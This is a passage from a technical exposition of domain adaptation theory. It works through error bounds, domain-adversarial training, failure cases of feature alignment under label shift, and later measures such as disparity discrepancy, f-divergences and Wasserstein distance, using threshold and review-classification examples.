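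Even the pattern describes the bound and may not describe the data. In the threshold example with a true threshold of 0.6 in both domains, $d$ is 1 and $A$ is 0.5, so under the simplified formula, the source data should be discarded once there are four labelled target examples. Discarding it would be a mistake, because the source has plenty of correctly labelled inputs on both sides of 0.6, and enough of them would locate the threshold exactly.

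The 2007 and 2010 papers extend the method to several sources, each with its own weight. One of the bounds uses the divergence between the target and the weighted mixture of sources, which can be much smaller than the divergence from any single source. Blitzer and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that predicts a person's sex from their height. If the training data contain a larger share of women than the target population, equal weights put the dividing line in the wrong place, and giving the men more weight corrects it.

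## Does making the two domains look alike lower the target error?

Making the domains look alike lowers the target error on some tasks and raises it on others, and it is often impossible to tell which will happen from unlabelled target data. The idea comes from the divergence term of the Ben-David bound. The retailer cannot change how customers write about books and kitchenware, but can change the features the classifier uses. If those features have nearly the same distribution for both kinds of review, the divergence is close to 0, and the target error should not be much higher than the source error, provided that λ is small.

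### Domain-adversarial training

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) turned this idea into a training method. A domain-adversarial neural network, or DANN, has a feature extractor and two classifiers that use its features. The label classifier predicts whether a review is positive, and the domain classifier predicts whether it came from the source or the target. Training adjusts the features so that the label classifier does well on the source while the domain classifier does badly.

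Let $\theta_f$, $\theta_y$ and $\theta_d$ be the weights of the feature extractor, the label classifier and the domain classifier. The label loss $L_y^i$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the label classifier gives to the correct label of example $i$. The domain loss $L_d^i$ is the same quantity for the correct domain. With $n$ labelled source examples and $n'$ unlabelled target examples, the objective is

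$$E(\theta_f,\theta_y,\theta_d) = \frac1n\sum_{i \in S} L_y^i(\theta_f,\theta_y) \;-\; \gamma\left(\frac1n\sum_{i \in S} L_d^i(\theta_f,\theta_d) + \frac1{n'}\sum_{i \in T} L_d^i(\theta_f,\theta_d)\right).$$

Training looks for a point where $\theta_f$ and $\theta_y$ minimise $E$ and $\theta_d$ maximises it. Because of the minus sign, maximising $E$ over $\theta_d$ makes the domain classifier as accurate as possible, while minimising it over $\theta_f$ makes the domains hard to separate. The number $\gamma$ sets the weight given to making the domains hard to separate, relative to accuracy on the source.

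Standard training software works backwards through a network to find how each weight affects the loss, then adjusts every weight to lower the loss. Ganin and colleagues put a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier to train the two in opposite directions. The layer passes features forward unchanged and multiplies the backward signal by −1. A single training step therefore improves the domain classifier and changes the features to make its task harder.

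The label loss is a proxy for the source error, and the domain loss for the H-divergence between the source and target features. Ganin and colleagues justify the method with the 2006 version of the bound, and add that the class of domain classifiers should include the class of label classifiers. The corrected bound also requires a domain classifier that can pick out the sets on which two label classifiers disagree. A linear domain classifier cannot do this for linear label classifiers, but one with hidden layers can come close.

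The method could work very well on images. When the source was computer-generated numbers and the target was photographs of house numbers, DANN closed almost 80% of the gap in target error between a network trained on source labels and one trained on target labels.

On the Amazon reviews, the gain was much smaller. Averaged over the twelve pairs of departments, DANN classified 76.3% of target reviews correctly, compared with 76.1% for the same network without adversarial training. DANN had still made the domains more alike. When Ganin and colleagues trained new linear classifiers to separate the domains, DANN's features gave a clearly lower proxy distance than the ordinary network's.

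In the same experiments, a marginalised stacked denoising autoencoder raised accuracy while making the domains easier to tell apart. It learns features by reconstructing corrupted reviews, as the network of Glorot and colleagues did. An ordinary network trained on these features averaged 80.3%, four points more than on the original word counts, although the proxy distance went up. This result is consistent with the theorem, which only sets an upper limit on the error, though Ganin and colleagues remark that it seems to contradict the theory. It is, however, evidence against divergence as the explanation of transfer between these departments. Part of the increase in proxy distance may come from the size of the new representation, which has 30,000 numbers per review instead of 5,000 and so gives a linear classifier more ways to separate the domains. Adding DANN reduced the proxy distance sharply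 and raised the average to 81.3%.

### What happens to the joint error

DANN's objective does not use target labels, so nothing in it keeps λ small. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, prove that learning features can raise λ but not lower it. Once training has fixed a feature map, the only available classifiers are those that apply a label classifier to its features, and these are a subset of the classifiers the network could have expressed. Because the divergence is the largest gap in disagreement rates over the available classifiers, restricting them to a subset can lower it but not raise it. λ is the smallest joint error over the same classifiers, so it stays the same or rises.

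Measuring how much λ rises in practice is hard because it requires target labels. In *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization*, Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang (2021) say the extent of the increase is unclear and assume that λ stays small.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, constructed a case in which it rises as far as it can. Source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0 and have label 1 above −0.5. Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2 and have label 1 below 1.5. A classifier that gives label 1 to everything between −0.5 and 1.5 makes no errors in either domain, so λ is 0 for the class of intervals. Now apply the feature map

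$$g(x) = \begin{cases} x+1 & \text{if } x \le 0,\\ x-1 & \text{if } x > 0.\end{cases}$$

The features are uniform between 0 and 1 in both domains, so no domain classifier can do better than chance. But in the source, the correct label is 1 for features above 0.5 and 0 for those below, and in the target these labels are swapped. Any label a classifier gives to a feature value is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other. The classifier's source and target errors always add up to 1, so a classifier with a source error of 0 gets every target input wrong.

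Mapping target inputs to $2-x$ instead of $x-1$ removes the problem. The target features are still uniform between 0 and 1, but the label is now 1 for features above 0.5, as in the source. The table gives the terms of the bound for a classifier with no source error. The first row uses the interval classifier that is correct in both domains.

| Feature map | Source error | Half the divergence | λ | Bound | Target error |
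|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Target becomes $x-1$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Target becomes $2-x$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bound holds in every row. In the second row, the feature map lowers the divergence and raises λ by exactly the same amount, but only the divergence can be estimated from unlabelled data. DANN's objective has the same value for both aligned maps, so minimising it does not favour the harmless one. Using no alignment would have been safer than choosing the wrong map. Without alignment, a threshold at −0.5, learned from the source, labels every target input 1 and is wrong on half of them.

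Tuning the settings by reverse validation would not reveal the error either. Ganin and colleagues used this method, which needs no target labels, to tune DANN on reviews. It labels the target examples with the trained classifier, trains a second classifier on those labels to adapt from target to source, and tests the second classifier on labelled source examples. With the harmful map, the first classifier labels every target example wrongly, but the second still predicts the correct source labels, so the test shows no errors.

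A feature extractor can also fail by discarding the wrong information. In an example by Johansson and colleagues, inputs are points in a square, and the label is 1 in the upper half. Source inputs fill the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and target inputs fill the other two. Suppose the feature extractor keeps only one coordinate. Each coordinate is uniformly distributed in both domains, and each predicts the source labels perfectly, because the upper source points are all on the left and the lower ones are all on the right. Keeping the vertical coordinate gives a target error of 0, but keeping the horizontal one gives a target error of 1, because the upper target points are on the right. The horizontal coordinate fails even though both domains have the same labelling rule and the vertical coordinate is aligned and predicts perfectly in both.

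### Limits on every method

No method without target labels, including DANN, can solve this problem in general. Ben-David, Lu and colleagues proved that under covariate shift, neither a small λ nor a small divergence is enough on its own. Each proof uses two tasks that give the learner identical data but require opposite answers.

For a small divergence, the proof uses points that alternate along a line, as in the earlier example with 1,000 points. The source points all have label 0. The target points lie between them and either all have label 1 or all have label 0. Both labellings are consistent with covariate shift, since the domains have no points in common. Any classifier's target errors under the two labellings add up to 1, so for every pair of samples, the method's classifier has an error of at least 1/2 under at least one labelling. Therefore, under one of the two labellings, the error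 is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2, however large the samples are.

λ is small in an example where the classifiers give label 1 below a threshold and label 0 above it. Source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.85 and 0.95 and label 1 elsewhere. Target inputs lie between 0.95 and 1, and either all have label 1 or all have label 0. The proof again alternates source and target points in that stretch to satisfy covariate shift. If the target labels are 1, a threshold of 1 makes no target errors and is wrong on a tenth of the source, so λ is 0.10. If they are 0, a threshold of 0.85 makes no target errors and is wrong on a twentieth of the source, so λ is 0.05. But half the divergence is about 0.95, because the stretch above 0.95 contains the whole target and only a twentieth of the source.

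Training on the source alone gives a threshold of 0.85, which labels every target input 0. Reweighting the source to resemble the target makes the result depend on the source examples above 0.95, and labels every target input 1. Each method has a target error of 0 in one task and 1 in the other. Shrinking the interval that contains the target would make the two tasks even more alike and bring λ closer to 0, but it would not help either method.

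The theorems still allow adaptation to succeed in several cases. If the divergence and λ are both small, ordinary training on the source is enough, and Ben-David, Lu and colleagues note that the covariate shift assumption is then redundant. Labelled target examples or a justified assumption about the labels would also distinguish the two tasks in each pair. In the example with alternating points, assuming that close neighbours usually have the same label would rule out the labelling in which every target point has label 1.

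Unlabelled target examples can also provably help. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that under covariate shift, even with strong further assumptions, the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, though, most of those examples can be unlabelled target inputs, and the number of labelled source examples needed depends only on the VC dimension in the usual way. This would suit the retailer, who has plenty of unlabelled reviews, although the number of possible reviews is enormous.

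### When class frequencies differ

The failures described so far occur when alignment matches inputs with opposite labels. Label shift causes a different problem. If the features are perfectly aligned, a classifier that uses them predicts each class at the same rate in both domains, so some predictions must be wrong when the true class frequencies differ between the domains.

Zhao and colleagues express this as a lower bound on the sum of the two errors. They measure the difference between distributions $P$ and $Q$ by the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares each of them with their average $M = (P+Q)/2$:

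$$d_{JS}(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac12 \sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \tfrac12 \sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}}.$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. (For continuous features, integrals replace the sums.) Let $D_S^Y$ and $D_T^Y$ be the distributions of labels in the two domains, and $D_S^Z$ and $D_T^Z$ the distributions of features. If the labels differ at least as much as the features, every classifier $h$ on features $g(x)$ satisfies

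$$\varepsilon_S(h \circ g) + \varepsilon_T(h \circ g) \;\ge\; \tfrac12\Bigl(d_{JS}(D_S^Y, D_T^Y) - d_{JS}(D_S^Z, D_T^Z)\Bigr)^2.$$

The proof goes from the source's true labels to the target's true labels by way of the predictions. Write $D_S^{\hat Y}$ and $D_T^{\hat Y}$ for the distributions of predicted labels. The Jensen–Shannon distance obeys the triangle inequality, so

$$\begin{aligned}
d_{JS}(D_S^Y, D_T^Y) &\le d_{JS}(D_S^Y, D_S^{\hat Y}) + d_{JS}(D_S^{\hat Y}, D_T^{\hat Y}) + d_{JS}(D_T^{\hat Y}, D_T^Y) \\
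&\le \sqrt{\varepsilon_S(h \circ g)} + d_{JS}(D_S^Z, D_T^Z) + \sqrt{\varepsilon_T(h \circ g)}.
\end{aligned}$$

The middle term in the second line follows because the classifier computes its predictions from the features alone, so the predictions cannot differ between domains by more than the features do. The outer terms follow from a lemma that an accurate classifier must predict the classes at roughly their true frequencies. Moving the feature distance to the left, squaring both sides and applying $(\sqrt a + \sqrt b)^2 \le 2(a+b)$ gives the theorem.

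The theorem's lower bound is often weak. For books and kitchenware in the full Amazon data, with perfectly aligned features, it guarantees only that the errors in the two departments add up to at least 0.005. A simpler argument gives a higher bound. A classifier's error is at least the difference between how often it predicts "negative" and how often reviews are negative. Under perfect alignment, it predicts "negative" equally often in both departments, so its two errors add up to at least the difference between the departments' shares of negative reviews, which is 20.96% − 12.08%, or about 0.089.

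In Zhao and colleagues' theorem, aligning the features raises a lower bound on the sum of the source and target errors. This does not establish their conclusion that, under substantial label shift, aligning the features and reducing the source error will only increase the target error, because the target error may start well above the bound and still fall. As they point out, the theorem also does not explain the failure in their counterexample, where half the labels in each domain are 1, so the lower bound is 0, but the errors add up to 1.

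They trained DANN to transfer between three collections of digit images whose class frequencies differ. In all four transfers they plotted, target accuracy rose quickly, peaked in fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while training accuracy on the source data kept improving. The decline is consistent with the theory, but overfitting to the source data could produce a similar curve.

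Johansson and colleagues varied the class frequencies directly. They used the MNIST handwritten digits as the source, and the same images with some digits removed as the target. A network trained only on the source should do well, because it has seen every kind of target image. DANN became steadily worse as they removed more digits. When the target instead had digits superimposed on colour photographs, DANN did better than source-only training until enough digits were missing.

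They then kept DANN's features fixed and fitted a new label classifier to them using target labels. This classifier did almost as well as a network trained entirely on labelled target data. The features thus still contained the information needed to recognise the target digits, but the label classifier learned from the source did not fit where alignment had placed those digits in feature space.

### Overlap instead of equality

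The experiment with missing digits suggests a weaker requirement. If the target contains only the digits 5 to 9, a classifier trained on all ten digits needs no alignment, because the source already covers the target. Johansson and colleagues therefore replace the divergence with a measure of how much of the target lies where source examples are rare. Let $\phi$ be the feature map, $z = \phi(x)$ the features, $p_S$ and $p_T$ their densities in the two domains, and $\tau$ a cut-off below which the source density counts as too low. Under covariate shift, their bound for classification error is

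$$\varepsilon_T(f \circ \phi) \le \mathbb{E}_S\bigl[w(z)\,|f(z)-y|\bigr] + d_{\text{supp}} + \eta.$$

The weight $w(z)$ is $p_T(z)/p_S(z)$ where the source density is at least $\tau$, and 1 elsewhere. The support term $d_{\text{supp}}$ is how much the target's probability exceeds the source's in the region where the source density is below $\tau$. Both can be estimated without target labels.

In the earlier example, source inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and target inputs are uniform on [0.25, 0.75]. If the inputs themselves are the features, the source covers the target, so the support term is 0 for any $\tau$ up to 1. The weight is 2 inside the target's range and 0 outside, which makes the weighted source error equal to the target error. The new bound is therefore exact, whereas the Ben-David bound for thresholds adds 0.5 for the divergence. However, weights can be very large where the source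 density is low, and a few source examples then determine most of the estimate.

The last term, $\eta$, measures the error due to information that the feature map discards. It is the classifier's error on the target's features with the target's labels, minus its error on the same features with the source's labels. If $\phi$ is invertible, meaning that no two inputs have the same features, $\eta$ is 0 under covariate shift. In the counterexample by Zhao and colleagues, the harmful map gives the inputs −0.25 and 1.75 the same feature value, 0.75, although their labels differ. For the classifier with no source error, $\eta$ and the bound are both 1.

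Invertible features would avoid this problem, but they cannot make the source cover more of the target. As a compromise, Johansson and colleagues suggest also training the network to approximately reconstruct the input from its features. Their argument that this keeps $\eta$ small relies on a conjecture, and $\eta$, like λ, depends on target labels.

### Aligning each class separately

Another response is to stop asking for equal distributions of features overall, and to ask for equal distributions within each class. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, define generalised label shift as the condition that, for every label $y$,

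$$D_S(Z \mid Y=y) = D_T(Z \mid Y=y).$$

Ordinary label shift assumes that the raw inputs of each class have the same distribution in both domains. This is often unrealistic, since a drawing and a photograph of the same digit may share almost no pixels. Generalised label shift only requires the features of each class to have the same distribution, so both the inputs and the class frequencies can differ between domains. A perfect classifier's predictions, used as features, meet this condition, but their overall distribution differs between domains whenever the class frequencies do.

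With $k$ classes, every classifier satisfies

$$|\varepsilon_S - \varepsilon_T| \le \|D_S^Y - D_T^Y\|_1 \cdot \mathrm{BER}_S + 2(k-1)\,\Delta_{CE}.$$

Here $\|D_S^Y - D_T^Y\|_1$ is the sum of the differences in class frequency, and $\mathrm{BER}_S$ is the classifier's error rate on its worst class in the source. $\Delta_{CE}$ is the largest difference between the domains in how often the classifier mistakes one given class for another, and it is 0 under generalised label shift. The bound does not contain λ. It is useful for the full Amazon data, where the class frequencies of books and kitchenware differ by 0.178 in total. If a classifier is wrong on at most 15% of each class of book reviews, and generalised label shift holds, its error on kitchenware is within 0.027 of its error on books.

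Tachet des Combes and colleagues train towards the condition without target labels, even though it compares features class by class. They reweight the source classes to match the target's class frequencies, then align the target's features with the reweighted source. They estimate the weights from the classifier's error rates on the source classes and its predictions on the target. Suppose half the source reviews are negative, and the classifier is right on 90% of each class. If it labels 34% of target reviews negative, the true proportion must be 30%, because 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 70% = 34%. Negative source reviews then get a weight of 0.6 and positive ones 1.4. With more classes, the same reasoning gives a system of linear equations, with constraints to keep sampling error from producing negative weights.

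Tachet des Combes and colleagues apply this reweighting to DANN and two related methods, and report better results for all three, with the largest gains where class frequencies differed most. One of the three, the conditional domain-adversarial network, already gives its domain classifier the label predictions along with the features, so that it can compare the domains class by class. They extend the lower bound of Zhao and colleagues to this method and to any number of classes, which shows that the bound still applies to it without the reweighting.

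Calculating the weights relies on generalised label shift, however, which unlabelled data cannot confirm. In the counterexample by Zhao and colleagues, the classifier makes no source errors and labels half the target inputs 1, so the estimated weights are both 1. The reweighted features match, but every target prediction is wrong. Matching the reweighted features guarantees generalised label shift if the feature space divides into regions that each contain a single class, the same one in both domains, but this is a strong assumption. When the reweighted features match and the source error is 0, generalised label shift holds exactly when the target error is 0, so assuming it amounts to assuming that adaptation has succeeded.

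A recent guarantee for alignment needs a similar assumption. *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) combines a domain classifier with contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to two altered copies of the same input and different features to different inputs. The network learns from unlabelled examples of both domains, then a label classifier learns from $m$ labelled source examples with the features held fixed. In tests on office objects with networks trained from scratch, the method outperformed comparable networks on four of six transfers.

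With enough unlabelled data, their theorem limits the excess error, measured by the training loss, to the order of $m^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, where $m$ is the number of labelled examples, $d$ is the number of features and $\beta$ describes how smooth the ideal functions are. For ten features and $\beta = 1$, halving this limit takes 4,096 times as many labelled examples. To carry the result over to the target, Jiao and colleagues assume that both the distribution of the features and the probability of each label given the features are the same in the two domains. Adversarial training works towards matching the feature distributions, but the theorem has to assume that the label probabilities match, and in the counterexample they don't.

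## Which later bounds measure the difference between domains better?

The largest improvement comes from comparing the trained classifier only with classifiers that also do well on the source. In the threshold problem, where source inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and target inputs on [0.5, 1.5], this lowers the divergence term from 0.5 to 0. Other successors to the 2010 bound cover more kinds of prediction or give an objective that is easier to train with, but in this problem they leave the term at 0.5 or raise it. All of these bounds either include a quantity that depends on target labels or assume something about those labels. Importance weighting removes the joint error under covariate shift, but only where the source covers the target.

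Unless stated otherwise, the calculations below use the case where the true threshold is 0.6 in both domains and the classifier's threshold is 0.5. The classifier's source and target errors are both 0.1, and the Ben-David bound is 0.6.

### Losses other than classification error

A retailer may want to predict star ratings, where 4 stars for a five-star review is a smaller mistake than 1 star. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extended the theory to such cases. Let $L(y, y')$ be the loss for predicting $y$ when the answer is $y'$, and let $L_S(h, h')$ and $L_T(h, h')$ be its averages over source and target inputs when $h'$ supplies the answers. The discrepancy distance is

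$$\mathrm{disc}_L(D_S, D_T) = \max_{h, h' \in \mathcal{H}} \bigl|L_S(h, h') - L_T(h, h')\bigr|.$$

For classification error, this is half the HΔH-divergence. For star ratings with $L = |y - y'|$, it is the most that the average gap, in stars, between two predictors' ratings can differ from one domain to the other.

Let $h_S^*$ and $h_T^*$ be the best predictors in the class for each domain. The new bound is

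$$L_T(h, f_T) \le L_T(h_T^*, f_T) + L_S(h, h_S^*) + \mathrm{disc}_L(D_S, D_T) + L_S(h_S^*, h_T^*).$$

The proof first uses the triangle inequality to bound the target loss between $h$ and $f_T$ by the loss between $h$ and $h_T^*$ plus the loss between $h_T^*$ and $f_T$. Measuring the loss between $h$ and $h_T^*$ on the source instead of the target adds at most the discrepancy. A second use of the triangle inequality bounds this source loss by the loss between $h$ and $h_S^*$ plus the loss between $h_S^*$ and $h_T^*$. The loss function therefore has to satisfy the triangle inequality. Absolute error does, but squared error does not, because the squared distance from 1 star to 3 stars is 4, while the squared distances from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 add up to only 2.

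The bound replaces λ with the best achievable target error and the disagreement, on source data, between the best source predictor and the best target predictor. Both terms still depend on target labels, but the bound counts label noise only once. For identical domains with 5% of labels randomly wrong, the Ben-David bound on the best classifier's error is 0.15, and this bound is 0.05.

The new bound can also be larger than the old one. Suppose $h_T^*$ makes no target errors but is wrong on half of the source, and $h_S^*$ makes no source errors but is wrong on 1% of the target. Then λ is at most 0.01, but $L_S(h_S^*, h_T^*)$ is 0.5. In the threshold problem both bounds are 0.6.

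Mansour and colleagues also estimate the discrepancy with Rademacher complexity instead of the VC dimension. Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can fit random labels on the sample, and it can give much smaller sampling terms when the data are favourable. It does not improve the bound for thresholds. With 1,000 inputs from each domain, the sampling terms come to about 0.6 even with the better of the constants they give, compared with 0.55 in Theorem 2.

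A second result bounds how much the retailer loses by training on the source instead of the target. It covers methods such as kernel ridge regression, which penalise complicated functions by $r$ times their squared norm. If the kernel never exceeds 1 and the loss changes no faster than the prediction, the losses of the source-trained and target-trained predictors differ by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{disc}_L/r}$ on every input, where $\mathrm{disc}_L$ is the discrepancy between the two samples. Mansour and colleagues assume here that the class contains the target's labelling rule and that the source labels match this rule on the sampled inputs.

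This led them to reweight the source examples to minimise the discrepancy. Reweighting cannot help where there are no source examples. If a region contains a tenth of the target inputs and no source inputs, the discrepancy stays at 0.1 or more, whatever the weights. In the threshold problem, half of the target inputs lie above 1, so no reweighting can bring the discrepancy below 0.5.

### Fixing the trained classifier

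The HΔH-divergence covers every pair of classifiers, but the proof of the Ben-David bound only needs the pair $h$ and $h^*$, and the retailer knows $h$, the trained classifier. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation*, therefore keep $h$ fixed and search only over the second classifier. Their disparity discrepancy is

$$d_{h,\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) = \sup_{h' \in \mathcal{H}} \bigl(\varepsilon_T(h, h') - \varepsilon_S(h, h')\bigr),$$

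and every $h$ in the class satisfies $\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + d_{h,\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda$. There is no absolute value because only a higher rate of disagreement on the target can hurt. The new term can never exceed half the HΔH-divergence, and λ is the same as before.

How much this helps depends on the domains. With the source on [0, 1] and the target on [0.25, 0.75], half the HΔH-divergence is 0.5, but the disparity discrepancy for a classifier with threshold 0.5 is only 0.25. In the main threshold problem, the disparity discrepancy is still 0.5, because a second classifier with threshold 1.5 disagrees with the trained one on the entire target and on half of the source.

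Zhang and colleagues designed the main version of their bound for classifiers that score every class and choose the highest, as neural networks do. Half the difference between the score of a label and the best score among the others is the margin. The margin loss is 1 for a negative margin, falls in a straight line to 0 at a margin of $\rho$, and stays there. It is never below the classification error, so a classifier that is right by a narrow margin still incurs some loss. With $f$ for the scoring function and $h_f$ for its chosen labels, the bound is

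$$\varepsilon_T(h_f) \le \varepsilon_S^{(\rho)}(f) + d_{f,\mathcal{F}}^{(\rho)}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda_\rho,$$

where all three terms on the right use the margin loss. In the middle term, the second scoring function has to agree or disagree with $h_f$ by a margin.

A larger $\rho$ raises the source term and $\lambda_\rho$ but shrinks the sampling terms, which are divided by $\rho$. The sampling terms also grow with the number of classes $k$, and their largest coefficient is $2k^2/\rho$, which multiplies a Rademacher complexity. For 31 classes and a margin $\rho$ of log 4, this coefficient is almost 1,400.

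The bound leads directly to a training method. A second classifier on top of the same features is trained to agree with the main one on source examples and disagree on target examples, while the feature extractor is trained to prevent that combination. On Office-31, a set of photographs of office objects from three sources, the method classified 88.9% of target images correctly on average, compared with 82.2% for DANN and 76.1% without adaptation. All three started from the same network, pre-trained on the ImageNet photo collection. When Zhang and colleagues raised the margin setting from its lowest value, accuracy rose from 87.6% to 88.9% and then fell to 88.6%, which fits the trade-off in the theorem.

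### f-divergences and the absolute value

With an unrestricted domain classifier, DANN minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is not the same as the HΔH-divergence. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is one of the f-divergences, which have the form $D_\phi(P\,\|\,Q) = \mathbb{E}_Q[\phi(p/q)]$, where $p$ and $q$ are the densities and $\phi$ is a convex function with $\phi(1) = 0$. For example, $\phi(x) = x\log x$ gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In *f-Domain-Adversarial Learning*, Acuna, Zhang and colleagues (2021) set out to prove a bound for the whole family, so that the theory would cover the divergences that people minimise in practice.

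They start from a standard way to estimate an f-divergence without knowing the densities. For any function $g$ in a suitable range, $\mathbb{E}_P[g] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\phi^*(g)]$ is at most $D_\phi(P\,\|\,Q)$, where $\phi^*(t) = \sup_x\{xt - \phi(x)\}$. Acuna and colleagues let $g$ be the disagreement $\ell(h, h')$ between the trained classifier and a second one, which gives

$$D^{\phi}_{h,\mathcal{H}} = \sup_{h' \in \mathcal{H}} \Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_{S}[\ell(h, h')] - \mathbb{E}_{T}[\phi^*(\ell(h, h'))]\,\Bigr|.$$

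The target error is then at most $\varepsilon_S(h) + D^{\phi}_{h,\mathcal{H}} + \lambda$. The definition of $D^{\phi}_{h,\mathcal{H}}$ takes an absolute value because it subtracts the target term from the source term, while the proof uses the reverse. Since $\phi^*(t) \ge t$, the reversed difference is at least $\varepsilon_T(h, h') - \varepsilon_S(h, h')$, which gives the bound.

With the absolute value, however, the term can exceed the divergence it came from. If the two domains are identical and $h' = h$, the disagreement is 0 everywhere. For the KL divergence, Acuna and colleagues use $\phi^*(t) = e^{t-1}$, and $\phi^*(0)$ is about 0.37. The term is therefore at least 0.37 when the KL divergence is 0. This contradicts their Lemma 1, in which the f-divergence is an upper bound on the term. Wang and Mao (2024), in *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation*, traced the mistake to the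 proof, which bounds the largest value of an expression and then treats this as a bound on its largest absolute value, even though the expression can be far below zero.

Wang and Mao drop the absolute value and exchange the roles of the domains, so that the target comes first. They also let the disagreement be rescaled and shifted before the comparison. Their term is 0 for identical domains and never exceeds the true f-divergence. For the KL divergence and classification error, the rescaling and shifting can be worked out exactly, and the term becomes

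$$D^{\mathrm{KL}}_{h,\mathcal{H}} = \sup_{h' \in \mathcal{H}} \mathrm{kl}\bigl(\varepsilon_T(h, h')\,\|\,\varepsilon_S(h, h')\bigr), \qquad \mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

A divergence is not a difference in error rates, so a further step has to convert it into one. This introduces a square root:

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \sqrt{2\,D^{\mathrm{KL}}_{h,\mathcal{H}}} + \lambda.$$

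In the threshold problem, the full KL divergence of the target from the source is infinite because half of the target lies where there are no source inputs, but the restricted version is finite. The second classifier, with threshold 1.5, disagrees with the trained one on all of the target and half of the source, which gives $\mathrm{kl}(1\,\|\,0.5) = \ln 2$, or 0.69. The square-root term in the bound is then 1.18, so the bound is vacuous. Pinsker's inequality would halve this term to 0.59. The older term with the absolute value is 0.5 here, so removing the absolute value tightens the measure of difference but does not always tighten the bound.

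For classification error, neither version can give a tighter bound than the disparity discrepancy, because both are upper estimates of the same gap, $\varepsilon_T(h, h') - \varepsilon_S(h, h')$, and Zhang and colleagues use the largest such gap. The advantage of f-divergences is in training. Acuna and colleagues had left the absolute value out of their algorithm, and when Wang and Mao put it back, the estimated divergence became extremely large on both transfers they tried. Wang and Mao's best variant reached 90.1% accuracy on Office-31, compared with 89.5% for Acuna and colleagues' method and 88.9% for Zhang and colleagues'. This order is the reverse of what the threshold problem would suggest, so the accuracies are poor evidence about which bound is tighter.

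### Comparing only with good source classifiers

In the threshold problem, every term stays so high because of the second classifier, which has a threshold of 1.5. Its source error is 0.4, so it is a poor candidate for $h^*$.

Wang and Mao exclude such classifiers with a technique called localisation, which they take from earlier work. Let $\mathcal{H}_r$ contain only the classifiers with a source error of at most $r$. They apply this to f-divergences, where it also removes the square root, at the price of a term for how much these classifiers disagree on the source. The idea is simpler with the disparity discrepancy. Running the proof of the Ben-David bound with the best joint classifier in $\mathcal{H}_r$ gives

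$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \sup_{h' \in \mathcal{H}_r}\bigl(\varepsilon_T(h, h') - \varepsilon_S(h, h')\bigr) + \lambda_r,$$

where $\lambda_r$ is the smallest joint error in $\mathcal{H}_r$.

For any $r$ below 0.4, the remaining thresholds lie between 0.2 and 1. A classifier with any of these thresholds disagrees with the trained classifier on an interval below 1, and no such interval is more probable in the target than in the source. The middle term is therefore 0 and the bound is 0.1, which equals the target error. The bound also equals the target error for the other two classifiers in the earlier table, at 0.3 and 0.9.

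Localisation requires little beyond what the retailer already assumes. Anyone who assumes that λ is at most 0.05 can set $r$ to 0.05. The best joint classifier then has a source error of at most 0.05, so it belongs to $\mathcal{H}_r$ and $\lambda_r$ equals λ. If the assumption is wrong, $\lambda_r$ may be larger than λ, and the retailer cannot detect this from unlabelled data.

The gain depends on the class being simple. Suppose the class also contains classifiers that label inputs 1 only between two thresholds. The one with thresholds 0.6 and 1 makes no source errors, so localisation cannot exclude it. It disagrees with the trained classifier on 60% of the target and 10% of the source, which brings the middle term back to 0.5. A large neural network can express many classifiers of this kind. In one of the Office-31 runs by Zhang and colleagues, the margin version of the term reached 1 when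 they did not train the features to lower it.

### Wasserstein distance and steepness

The measures so far compare how often inputs fall into certain sets, but do not account for how far apart the inputs are. If every target input lies very close to a source input but the two never coincide, the divergence is still as large as possible for a class that can pick out any set of inputs. The Wasserstein distance, $W_1$, avoids this problem because it is the minimum average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other.

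Shen, Qu and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, assume that each $h$ outputs a number between 0 and 1 and has a Lipschitz constant of at most $K$, so that its output changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance between inputs. Then $|h - h'|$ changes by at most $2K$ per unit. The average of a function with constant $2K$ can differ between two distributions by at most $2K$ times their Wasserstein distance. Using this in the Ben-David proof in place of the divergence gives

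$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + 2K\,W_1(D_S, D_T) + \lambda.$$

Here the errors are averages of $|h - f|$, and λ is the smallest joint error among functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most $K$. A smaller $K$ lowers the middle term but may raise λ, which still depends on target labels.

In the threshold problem $W_1$ is 0.5, since every source input has to move 0.5 to the right. The bound does not apply to thresholds, because a jump from 0 to 1 has no finite Lipschitz constant. A ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.1 has $K = 10$, which makes the middle term 10. The term falls below 0.5 only if the ramp is more than 2 units long, but the data span only 1.5 units.

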